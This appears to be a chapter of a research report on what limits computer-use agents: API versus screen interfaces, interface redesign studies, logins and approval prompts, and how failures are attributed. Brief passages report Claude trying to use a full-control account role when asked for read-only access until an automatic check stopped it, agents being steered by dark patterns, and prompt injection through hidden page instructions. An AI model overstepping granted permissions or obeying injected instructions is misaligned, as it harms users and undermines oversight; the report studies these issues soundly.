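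In November 2026, Aggarwal and Welleck published a direct test on four unusual tasks. In two, the agent finds its way through a building, following a written description in one and chatting with a guide in the other. In the third, it marks part of a 3D scan, such as a drawer handle, and in the fourth, it picks out the objects in a video that match a description. For each task, they built a program with on-screen controls and offered the same operations through a text API. Each comparison tested one of Google's Gemini Flash models with both interfaces.

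The API was ahead by 4.0 points when the agent talked to a guide and by 1.2 on the video task. The screen was ahead by 1.3 points on the other navigation task and by 1.4 on the 3D scans. Coverage can't explain any of these differences, because both channels offered the same operations. But the researchers also designed the screens, giving each a small set of controls for its task. Office programs have hundreds of controls, many of them in nested menus, so the screen might hinder an agent more there.

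The experiments that used the same model in both channels give these results:

| Source | Model | Screen | Other channel | What the other channel offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Browsing* | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 29.2% | The websites' APIs |
| Yan and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.7% | 53.2% | Existing MCP tools |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | A fixed set of commands |
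| Zhou and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | A fixed set of commands |
| *Towards Universal Digital Agents* | Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 68.5% after audit | A coding agent's normal tools |
| *Towards Universal Digital Agents* | GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 71.8% after audit | A coding agent's normal tools |
| Aggarwal and Welleck | Gemini Flash | 28.1 to 94.6 | 26.7 to 95.8 | The same operations as the screen |

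The API's early lead probably disappeared because models got better at using the screen. GPT-4o was so poor at browsing that even incomplete APIs doubled its score, whereas later models had much less to gain. But better screen use can't explain the differences among the 2026 results, since Claude Opus 4.7 had a large gap between API and screen in one experiment and a much smaller one in another. The gaps are larger where an agent had to work with a fixed set of tools or commands, and smallest where both channels offered the same operations.

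An agent may therefore score low through an API only because the API is incomplete, or low through the screen because it clicks badly. An agent that completes a task through either channel has the cognitive skill for that task, at least when the answer isn't built into the commands. Testers comparing that skill with a person's should try both channels before concluding that the agent lacks it.

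## How much does interface design change what an agent can do?

Even within one channel, a redesign can change an agent's success rate by tens of percentage points. For example, a command line can offer one command for a common job instead of making the agent combine five, and a web page can list its options instead of hiding them behind a menu. Most of the largest gains were measured on older or smaller models, on tasks that researchers chose because the redesign affects them. But letting models read the full code of a web page has helped stronger models more than weaker ones.

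### The agent-computer interface

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) introduced the term *agent-computer interface* for the commands an agent can use and the form of the computer's responses. They argued that language models are a new kind of user and that the Linux shell, which runs typed commands, suits them badly. For example, the shell has no simple command for replacing a few lines in the middle of a file, and it often prints nothing after an edit.

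SWE-agent adds a small set of commands to the shell. A file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time. An edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. If the edit introduces a serious error, such as a missing bracket, the program discards it and shows the model a description of the problem and a prompt to try again. Searches return at most 50 matches, and the program shortens all but the last five responses to a line each.

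The researchers tested SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from Python projects. The agent has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. They then changed one part of the interface at a time:

| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| SWE-agent, complete | 18.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| No error check on edits | 15.0% |
| Old responses kept in full | 15.0% |
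| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search results one at a time | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Plain shell | 11.0% |

One percentage point is only three tasks, so some of these differences could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the effect of the edit command. Without that command, the agent did no better than with a plain shell, even though it still had all the other aids.

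The one-at-a-time search copied the way code editors present results to people. A person skips matches that look irrelevant, but the agent tended to go through every one, sometimes until it ran out of budget. It solved fewer tasks this way than with no special search commands.

Another reported figure is SWE-agent's 10.7-point lead over the plain shell, but SWE-agent's instructions included a worked example and the shell agent's did not. The lead is 7 points when both have an example and 9 when neither does.

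By 2026 simple harnesses had largely caught up. SWE-bench's website now compares models through mini-SWE-agent, which gives them a shell and no special tools. Vals AI also uses it for its SWE-bench tests, so that the score depends on the model and not the harness. According to PT-Edge's *mini-swe-agent*, a directory entry from 2026, the program has about 100 lines of code and solves more than 74% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The 11% from 2024 was measured on a different set of tasks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but models no longer need special commands to do well.

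Agents might do even better with better commands. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) write in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* that the field has made three contradictory claims about which tools matter. In Gu and colleagues' phone experiments, simple tools clearly helped only the one model that often mishandled quotation marks, so better commands may now matter mainly for models with a particular weakness.

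### What the agent sees

An agent can receive a web page as a screenshot, as an accessibility tree or as HTML, the code from which the browser builds the page. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)", which takes up more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the accessibility tree. However, many websites have incomplete trees because their developers did not do the extra work. *OS-Omni* uses screenshots by default because not every application provides a clean text description of itself.

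In 2024 the usual advice was to give agents less to read. *AgentOccam* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) simplified what an agent saw and did on WebArena's websites, while keeping GPT-4 Turbo as the model. It removed actions that the agent used badly, such as hovering and pressing key combinations. It also removed scrolling, because the agent tended to scroll up and down when it was stuck, and showed it the whole page instead. It merged duplicate labels, turned tables into plain text and kept only the relevant parts of earlier pages. It also added two commands for making and dropping plans. The success rate rose from 16.5% to 43.1%.

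The planning commands are arguably a thinking aid rather than part of the interface, but the agent used them only 81 times in 812 tasks, so they probably explain little of the gain. Persistence may explain more. After the researchers changed the list of actions, the agent took 13.3 steps per task instead of 6.2, which suggests that it had been giving up early. The redesign didn't help on the 48 tasks that involve more than one site, where the agent completed seven, compared with eight before. These tasks require it to carry information from one site to another, which simpler pages don't make much easier.

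The advice to shorten pages soon became outdated for the best models. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, tested 330 office tasks from the WorkArena benchmark, such as ordering equipment and filtering lists. Each model received either the accessibility tree, at about 6,700 tokens per step, or the HTML, at about 57,000:

| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML |
|---|---|---|
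| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 49.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 46.7% | 38.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4% | 27.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.1 leads gpt-oss-20b by 9 points with the accessibility tree and by 46 points with HTML. Neither figure is the "true" difference in ability, so testing only one format would give a misleading idea of how far apart the models are.

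The HTML also contained information that the tree lacked, such as which element covers another. The stronger models seem to have used it to avoid clicking covered buttons. gpt-oss-20b more often tried to click elements that did not exist. The gains came mostly from filtering and sorting lists and reading charts, while GPT-5.1 did slightly worse at filling in forms.

More reasoning doubled GPT-5.1's gain from HTML, from 8.8 to 17.5 points. A long, untidy page is therefore less of an obstacle for a model that reasons longer, which makes it hard to separate interface friction from cognitive skill. Another comparison changed only the notation of the page. gpt-oss-20b completed 27.6% of the tasks when the HTML had its usual tags and 14.8% when indentation replaced them, a drop caused almost entirely by interface friction.

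Adding a screenshot to the accessibility tree raised the success of the stronger models by 1 to 7 points.

### Moved buttons, pop-ups and misleading pages

Most benchmarks use one fixed version of each program. *OpenApps* (2025) instead provides six simple apps, including a calendar and a messenger, whose appearance and content testers can change. Agents' success was fairly stable within one version of an app but could vary greatly between versions. An agent that passes a test on one calendar may therefore fail on another that a person would find just as easy.

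Small interface changes can make agents perform worse. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) cites a study in which changing the zoom level made agents worse at locating elements on the screen. *RealGUINoise* (2026) tests agents with changed fonts and with transparent layers that catch clicks meant for the page below. A person's click would land on the layer too, so the test with layers depends less on vision than on noticing that the click did nothing and trying something else.

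*Towards Enterprise-Ready Computer Using Generalist Agent* (Marreed, Oved et al., 2025) describes a web agent developed at IBM, in which one part planned and another carried out the plan. The planner often chose the right action, such as picking an item from a list, but the second part couldn't find the control on the page or operate the website's unusual version of it. Pop-ups sometimes covered what the agent needed to see. The developers added feedback after each action so that the agent could try another way. The agent eventually completed 61.7% of WebArena's tasks, but the developers had made so many other changes that it's unclear how much the feedback contributed.

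Timing is easier to isolate. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) uses five tasks in which the screen changes while the agent is still deciding, such as when a notification disappears or a button moves. Each agent must first pass a version in which the interface waits for it to act. If the agent then fails the timed version, the likely cause is the delay, because it has already shown that it can do the task.

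Other pages mislead on purpose with *dark patterns*, designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), 200 people did web tasks without knowing that the pages contained dark patterns. The patterns steered people in 31% of attempts on artificial pages and 33% on real ones. They steered agents in more than 70% of attempts, and were more effective on larger models and on models that reasoned more.

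*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 types of deceptive interface design. People fell for them out of habit or because they took mental shortcuts. Agents often failed to recognise them, and even when they did recognise them, they put finishing the task first. I would count most of the agents' failures as a lack of cognitive skill rather than friction, because the agent can see and press the right button but chooses the wrong one. Replacing the page with an honest one would raise the agent's score without improving its judgement.

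### Which usability principles carry over?

Designers have long followed rules of thumb for making software easy to use. The best known are ten by the usability expert Jakob Nielsen, such as keeping users informed and being consistent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, tested whether following them is enough for agents. They built versions of a word processor with the same 63 functions. The basic version followed Nielsen's rules. The revised versions also followed one or more of four rules for agents:

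- Keep important information plainly visible.
- Keep controls in the same place and make them work the same way.
- Provide an explicit control for every step, including going back.
- Write out common procedures where the agent can easily find them.

In one revised version, for example, buttons for rotating and moving a picture replaced dragging it with the mouse.

With all four rules applied, success rose from 13% to 59% for the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, from 12% to 54% for OpenCUA-7B and from 21% to 61% for Agent S3 running on GPT-5.4 Mini. The gain in everyday use would be much smaller, because Liu and colleagues designed the tasks around the parts of the screen they had changed. They also asked people to compare screenshots of the two designs, and most saw no difference in usability. But these people didn't use either design, so nobody knows whether they would have worked as quickly with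 the new one.

A language model sorted the failures into errors of perception, grounding and reasoning. When the researchers applied only the first rule, Agent S3 succeeded more often, but the share of its runs that failed through reasoning errors rose from 25% to 37%. Once it could find the buttons, it probably got far enough to make other mistakes. With all four rules, that share fell from 28% to 14%, although the model's reasoning ability had not changed. An interface can therefore cause failures that look like bad reasoning.

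Keeping state visible is the design principle with the strongest support. *Affora* found that agents on web pages often failed when a control's choices appeared only after a click. In one series of repairs, correcting the controls' underlying labels and roles raised the agents' success rate from 43% to 67%. Also keeping the choices and current state available raised it to 90%.

Clear error messages help too. *Affora* found that agents recovered better when a message named a remedy. Consistent with this, SWE-agent scored three points lower without its error check.

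The evidence on consistency is mixed. Keeping controls stable added 10 to 27 points in the word processor, but the largest of these gains varied widely between runs. *Affora* found no effect from keeping navigation the same across a website. An agent that reads each page from scratch benefits less from habit than a person does.

Descriptive labels matter more. In one set of administration pages, agents completed 23% of attempts when the label leading to the target gave no hint of it, and 64% after a redesign. When the label described the target well, they completed 79% before the redesign and 74% after.

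Short pointing distances save people time but make no difference to an agent that returns coordinates. Button size may still matter to the agent, because a small button is harder to find in a screenshot and easier to miss when clicking. In one of Liu and colleagues' revised screens, the only change was larger buttons.

Designers also try to spare people's memory, for example by splitting a long form into several short steps. In *Affora*'s tests, splitting a form made agents take more actions without clearly helping them finish. But agents have memory limits too. SWE-agent did worse when it was shown whole files or kept all its old output. Enomoto and colleagues found that a record of the last four pages raised GPT-5.1's success by 3 to 4 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 11 points when its reasoning was tightly limited. Agents seem to need the relevant information in view, and how much extra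 information they can handle depends on the model.

In *Affora*'s tests, asking for confirmation only added steps, but the tests did not measure whether it prevented serious mistakes, which is its purpose. The tests also used only small and mid-sized models, so the leading models might respond differently.

### Working with a keyboard or a magnifier

*A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) compared people and agents under similar restrictions. Eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people attempted 60 everyday Windows tasks, such as making a chart in Excel. The blind and low-vision participants used *screen readers*, programs that read out what is on the screen, and worked entirely from the keyboard. Everyone could look up instructions online and had about eight minutes per task.

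Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the same tasks under three conditions: with a mouse and keyboard, with only the keyboard, and with the screen magnified to 150%, so that it saw only part of the desktop at a time.

| | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people | 99% | 92 seconds |
| Blind and low-vision people | 85% | 211 seconds |
| Claude, normal conditions | 78% | 325 seconds |
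| Claude, keyboard only | 42% | 651 seconds |
| Claude, magnified screen | 28% | 1,072 seconds |

The restrictions differed slightly between people and agents. The keyboard-only agent could still see the whole screen, but it couldn't use the screen reader's announcements, which tell blind people where they are in the interface. The researchers left their one magnifier user out of the analysis of how blind participants worked, so there is no human group to compare with the agent that used a magnified view. The agent was also allowed 100 steps in the restricted conditions but only 50 in the normal one.

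The agent scored 37 points lower without the mouse, although it understood the instructions as well as before. It did especially badly on media tasks, such as changing the speed of a video, completing 8% of them, while the blind participants completed 83%.

Much of that difference probably comes from practice. The blind participants had used screen readers for 14 years on average, and they used keyboard shortcuts about twice as often as the agent did. A sighted office worker who suddenly had to work without a mouse would be a fairer comparison, and might also struggle.

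Interface design can also prevent experienced people from completing a task. All eight blind participants failed a task that involved recording part of the screen because it required complicated shortcuts they didn't know, while all eight sighted participants completed it by dragging the mouse.

In all three conditions, the agent sometimes did the rest of a task but stopped without pressing "Save" or "Apply", a failure that had little to do with the restrictions. The blind participants routinely checked that an action had worked, even though checking took them longer than it would have taken the agent.

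### Interfaces built for agents

Some developers now build interfaces specifically for agents. WebMCP, a proposal from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, lets a website offer its functions to agents as tools. *Affora* tested tools of this kind alongside other ways of helping agents on the same group of purpose-built websites:

| Help for the agent | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
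| None | 46 of 60 |
| Extra accessibility labels and data | 45 of 60 |
| A text file of instructions | 60 of 60 |
| Redesigned pages | 60 of 60 |
| WebMCP-style tools, on the actions they covered | 55 of 55 |

The tools were tested on different tasks, so their perfect score doesn't show that they work better than the redesign. More surprisingly, providing the text file worked as well as rebuilding the pages, which suggests that the agents had mainly lacked information about the site and could operate it once they had that.

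Redesigning an interface helps agents only where the original has a fault. On WebShop, a simulated online shop with hidden option buttons, agents earned full marks in 9 of 117 attempts. *Affora*'s published rules changed nothing because they did not cover this kind of button. After *Affora*'s developer added a rule for it, that number rose to 80. On another shop, rebuilding components that already worked left the score at 7 of 40.

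In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, CLI-Anything's typed commands for desktop programs likewise became much more useful after GPT-5.5 filled the gaps in them.

Sometimes a better interface makes an agent more efficient. *webMCP* (2025), a separate proposal despite the name, reduced the number of tokens used in online shopping tasks by 78.6%. Response quality was 97.9% with it and 98.8% without it.

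*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that special interfaces like SWE-agent's are a temporary fix, and that developers should redesign software so that machines can use it directly. *Affora* argues for keeping one interface that both people and agents can read, because people need to see what an agent has changed, what is unfinished and what they can still undo. That benefit is plausible, but the paper did not test it with people.

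## How much do logins, blocks and approval steps hold agents back?

Access conditions are a separate kind of friction because they can stop an agent even when the interface is well designed. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, a personal agent from Meta, from its online store. Muse could no longer buy anything there, even if it understood a shopping order perfectly and knew which buttons to press.

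The total effect of logins, blocks and approval steps is hard to measure because benchmark designers usually remove these obstacles before testing. Some of the best figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reports that when Claude Code, a coding agent, stopped work on its own, 12% of the stops were to ask for missing credentials or access and 11% were to get approval.

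A website may require an agent to log in and then enter a code sent to the account owner's phone. It may also show a CAPTCHA, or its terms of service may forbid agents. The agent's own developer may limit which files it can open or which sites it can reach. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent whose terminal had only limited network access. The agent may also have to wait for its user's approval before it acts.

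### Obstacles that benchmarks remove

Most testers leave out OSWorld's eight Google Drive tasks, which involve signing in to an account. Leaving them out hardly affects the score. An agent that completes 86% of the other 361 tasks would score 84.1% on the full set if it failed all eight, and 86.3% if it passed them all. But eight tasks out of 369 is a small share for something as common in office work as signing in.

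The blocks that XLANG Lab found on live websites could matter more, since roughly 36 tasks rely on live web data. The final check records a blocked page as an ordinary failure. An agent that scores 86% fails about 50 tasks, so blocks could in principle cause most of its failures.

The true number is probably much smaller, because agents also fail on live websites for other reasons. One task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York for two adults next weekend. Epoch AI points out that the check looks for elements at exact positions in the code of TripAdvisor's pages, so a redesign of the site would make the task unsolvable. The agent would then get the same score as if the site had refused it access, even though the fault was in the test. To find out how much blocks matter, testers would have to record which pages refused the agent.

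WebArena avoids the problem because testers run its websites themselves, so no outside owner can block the agent or change the pages. This makes the results easier to repeat, which is useful in a test of cognitive skill. It also means the score measures performance on a web where every site lets agents in. Zhu and Cai list "live permissions" among the typical blind spots of benchmarks such as WebArena and OSWorld.

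### What a consumer agent may do

Agents that people use at home have to work with real accounts. OpenAI's *dots*, launched in September 2026, are assistants in ChatGPT that keep working between chats. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that each dot has its own computer and works in the apps its user connects.

Since 2 December, a dot can also sign in to websites with the user's saved logins. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the dot asks to sign in, and the user checks the address and approves. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. If the password is stored in the password manager 1Password, the AI model never receives it. One approval can therefore cover a lot of work, and a login is a smaller obstacle for a dot than it was for OSWorld's testers.

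Purchases need more attention from the user. In November OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which gives the dot a payment token in place of the card details. The user still has to review the items and the total, pick a card and confirm with a security check such as a fingerprint (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). If a dot finds the right product overnight, it can't buy it until the user wakes up. At first only Pro subscribers in the United States could use Wallet. OpenAI extended it to the cheaper Plus plan in December (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

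A user's consent is also not always enough. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that these settings control how ChatGPT uses access that already exists. They can't grant permissions in another company's software or override a workplace's rules. If an employee can only read a document, for example, letting the dot edit files won't allow it to change that document. Employers can keep dots out altogether. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that eligible Enterprise customers have had dots by default since 18 November, unless their administrator opts out.

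### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that the Assistant broke Amazon's terms of service by entering customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. The customers had asked the Assistant to shop for them, so the main question was whether it also needed Amazon's permission.

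In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney decided that it probably did and barred the Assistant from the store. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that Perplexity had the user's permission but not Amazon's authorization. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard legal publication, she relied on a decade-old case about access to a social media site.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, lifted the ban on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the reasoning. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, covers anyone who "accesses" a computer without authorization, so the court had to decide who had accessed Amazon's. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions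 for the next step. Only the user's machine communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the help of a tool.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, for instance, that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. The court said a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

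The ruling is a limited victory for shopping agents in general. It concerns only a temporary ban and two anti-hacking laws, one federal and one Californian, and it leaves open whether an agent breaks a contract when it ignores a site's terms. Cooley also warns that agents are at greater legal risk if they don't go through the user's computer. A dot's browser runs on OpenAI's computers, as Xcelcor notes, so OpenAI may have less protection than Perplexity.

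On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its decision in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The trial is set for 27 September 2027 (Miller, 2026, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*).

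Amazon can keep agents out without winning its case against Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit decided that Amazon could not, for now, have Perplexity's agent banned under the anti-hacking laws, but it did not order Amazon to let agents in. Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, after Meta declined a request to leave Amazon out of the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a pop-up about an "unauthorized AI agent". TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

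### How often people approve, interrupt and refuse

When Anthropic studied Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, it asked for the user's approval before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned off these requests completely in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic suggests that experienced users no longer check every action and instead step in when something goes wrong. They may also set harder tasks, which people interrupt more often.

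Claude Code stopped of its own accord for these reasons:

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| Offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| Clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| Ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| Get approval before acting | 11% |

The 12% is clearly interface friction. The 11% is harder to classify, because a model that checks before doing something risky may be showing good judgement. Both figures count stops, not lost time, which can range from seconds if the user has the password at hand to days if they have to ask the IT department. Claude Code's users are mostly programmers working on their own files, so agents in other jobs may be stopped by missing access more often.

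Anthropic also looked at almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer.

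Users rarely refuse an agent's requests for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them, so a job with 50 requests would have one or two refusals on average. A quarter of sessions began with these requests switched off.

Waiting for approval may matter more than refusals. If the user is watching and takes five seconds over each prompt, 50 prompts add about four minutes. If the user has gone to lunch, the first prompt can hold up the work for an hour. Such a pause lengthens a fast agent's total time by a larger proportion than a slow agent's.

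The same post gives a rough idea of how much the prompts reduce output. Claude Code's newer auto mode replaces most of them with an automatic check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Among business customers who adopted it, those using auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes ready for review. But these users chose auto mode and may already have been keener on agents. Pull requests also vary in size and quality. The prompts could therefore reduce output by much less than the 25% suggests.

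Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most plans in August 2026, so these approval figures are out of date for many users.

### Employees wait for access too

A new employee may also spend days waiting for an account or need a manager's signature to buy something. People told Hertzum and Hornbæk that repeated logins were among their everyday frustrations. It would be unfair to count such delays against an agent but not against a person.

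An employee who can't open a folder can ask a colleague to send the file. An agent can do this only if its harness gives it someone to ask. Claude Code can ask its user, but an agent on the original OSWorld has nobody to ask. A benchmark that withheld a password and offered no help would create a worse obstacle than most office workers face.

Employees are also legally responsible for what they do with their access. According to the financial site Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker asked at a hearing in the Amazon case whether an AI agent ever has intent. The court later treated the customer as the one who had accessed the store. If a person is responsible for what an agent does, an employer has a good reason to give the agent narrower rights than an equally skilled employee.

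To compare cognitive skill, testers can give the agent and the person working accounts and the same permissions before timing starts. To find out which would finish a job sooner, they should include the time each spends waiting. They should also count the time people spend approving the agent's actions, since the agent creates that work for them.

### Are the restrictions worth the delay?

Many of these restrictions exist because agents can do harm. Willison warns that an agent may accidentally delete the wrong files or follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document. He worries more about the second danger, known as *prompt injection*. OpenAI says its protections against it reduce the risk for dots but do not remove it.

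Anthropic gives an example of the first danger from its own offices. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to use a role with full control over the account. The automatic check caught the mismatch and stopped Claude. This took some time, but the agent would have been worse without the check.

For reasons like these, Zhu and Cai argue that people should let an agent do more only where there is evidence that they can detect its failures and recover from them safely. They also argue that needing human intervention does not always mean a system isn't really an agent. On this view, an agent that waits for a fingerprint before paying has not failed the shopping task.

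Other obstacles exist mainly because their designers had people in mind. A CAPTCHA can't distinguish a program attacking a site from one running an errand for a customer. A code sent to a phone works well if the account's owner is the one signing in. Hinderaker said the 1986 anti-hacking law was "not really built" to consider AI.

A block can also protect a company's business. Amazon objects on security grounds that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, although Meta says Muse can't see passwords. But Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, and on that point the shop's interests may differ from the customer's.

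Approval prompts have a sound purpose but may not achieve it. In an experiment for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Frequent prompts therefore seem to make people less careful.

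The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers at work might be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. The result also covers only dangerous commands, and an automatic check that blocked many harmless ones would add friction. At Gusto, a software company, the check blocks something in about 10% of sessions, but some of those blocks may have been justified.

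Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, but the experiment found a difference in the same direction.

People seem to pay attention when they have something they can judge. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of the single actions. Many of the plan rejections were probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that users had read the plans. A purchase, like a plan, is easier to judge than a line of code, since anyone can see whether it is the right television at the right price. Asking for a fingerprint before a purchase is probably worth the delay, but repeatedly asking for approval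 to run routine commands probably is not.

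## How can a gap be divided between interface and reasoning?

When a login page stops an agent, the record of the run usually shows it. Most failures are harder to explain. For example, an agent might click in several places, open the wrong menu, go back and save a file with a mistake in it. The agent may have misunderstood the task, mishandled the program, or done both.

Researchers can separate interface problems from reasoning problems by labelling the cause of each failure, giving the agent a perfect version of one component, or testing several models on several interfaces. Labelling takes the least effort but is the least reliable. The other two methods measure how performance changes when a component, model or interface is replaced. Neither gives a single correct percentage of the gap that is due to the interface, because an agent can fail a task for both reasons at once.

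### Labelling failures

Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed OSWorld runs by agents based on GPT-4V and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The share of failures caused by misclicks may be smaller, because the agents also misread instructions, overlooked things on the screen and didn't know the programs, and one run could contain several of these errors.

The benchmark's own results suggest that misclicks caused far fewer than 75% of the failures. GPT-4V completed 5.26% of the tasks from screenshots alone. If misclicks had been the only problem in three quarters of its failures, accurate clicking would have raised that to about 76%. When the researchers added the accessibility tree, which lists each element's position and size, GPT-4V completed 12.17%. The tree is an imperfect fix because it is long and can leave elements out, but such a small rise is still hard to reconcile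 with the researchers' view that GPT-4V planned well and executed badly. They based that view on comments in the agent's code, which often described the right steps.

When each failure gets only one label, a clicking error can hide a planning error. Suppose an agent filling the blank cells in a spreadsheet clicks on C15 instead of C14, and also plans to copy each value from the cell below instead of the cell above. An annotator limited to one label will probably choose the misclick, because it happens first and is easy to see in the screenshot. But the agent would have filled the table with wrong values even if it had clicked perfectly.

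Conversely, an interface problem can be mistaken for poor reasoning. A stray click may open a dialog box, and the agent may then lose track of what it was doing and forget part of the instruction. In Liu and colleagues' redesigned word processor, half as many runs failed through apparent reasoning errors with the same model once all four design rules were in place.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript. They mention MAST, a list of 14 failure types, whose developers often found agents failing to check the work in successful runs too. The 75% figure includes no comparison with successful runs. To judge how much misclicks matter, a reader would also need to know how often agents misclick and still succeed.

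More careful labelling rules help. In *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), annotators traced 204 failed OSWorld runs back from the final result to the earliest step that introduced a new error. They put 110 of the failures (54%) under "task reasoning and control", which covers errors such as breaking a constraint, skipping part of the task or misjudging progress. Before discussing their answers, two annotators agreed on the category in 94.6% of cases and on the exact step in 85.8%. This agreement is high, but it may be partly because they were checking diagnoses that a program had proposed.

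The apparent shift in the main problem, from clicking in 2024 to reasoning in 2026, is probably real in part, since most of the newer runs came from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which uses a screen far better than GPT-4V did. But the two studies also counted errors differently. Xie and colleagues counted every run that contained a misclick, while Zhang and colleagues counted only the first decisive error.

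Language models are poor substitutes for the human annotators. In the same study, they agreed with the annotators on the broad category in only 43% to 61% of cases.

Some researchers allow several labels per run. Annotators for *OSReward* (2026) could mark a failed run as a planning, action, perception and memory error at once. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes marking every point of failure, with separate labels for a click that misses its target and for a login wall or CAPTCHA that blocks a correct intention. Using several labels lets annotators record a bad plan even when the run also includes a misclick, but the labels don't show which error would have to be fixed for the task to succeed.

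Researchers need to label people's mistakes as well as agents' to explain a gap between them. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) labelled 100 recordings from AgentNet, a collection of human demonstrations, and found that the mistakes were mostly misclicks, typos and wrong menus. The demonstrators already knew the goal, so the recordings reveal little about how often people misunderstand a task.

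### Testing a label by running the task again

A researcher can check a failure's label by removing the supposed cause and letting the agent continue. Zhang and colleagues did this with 144 failures by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, restarting each run one step before the labelled error. The agent completed 20 of the 144 tasks when it received only its earlier history, and 46 when it also received the annotators' diagnosis and suggested correction.

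Such a test needs a control because some failures turn into successes on a second try without any diagnosis. Here 20 did, about one in seven, so only about 26 of the 46 recoveries are due to the diagnosis. A judge also compared the new runs with the old ones and found that the agent had got past the original error in 75 of the runs with a diagnosis. At least 29 of those runs still failed, so the labelled error, though real, was not the only obstacle.

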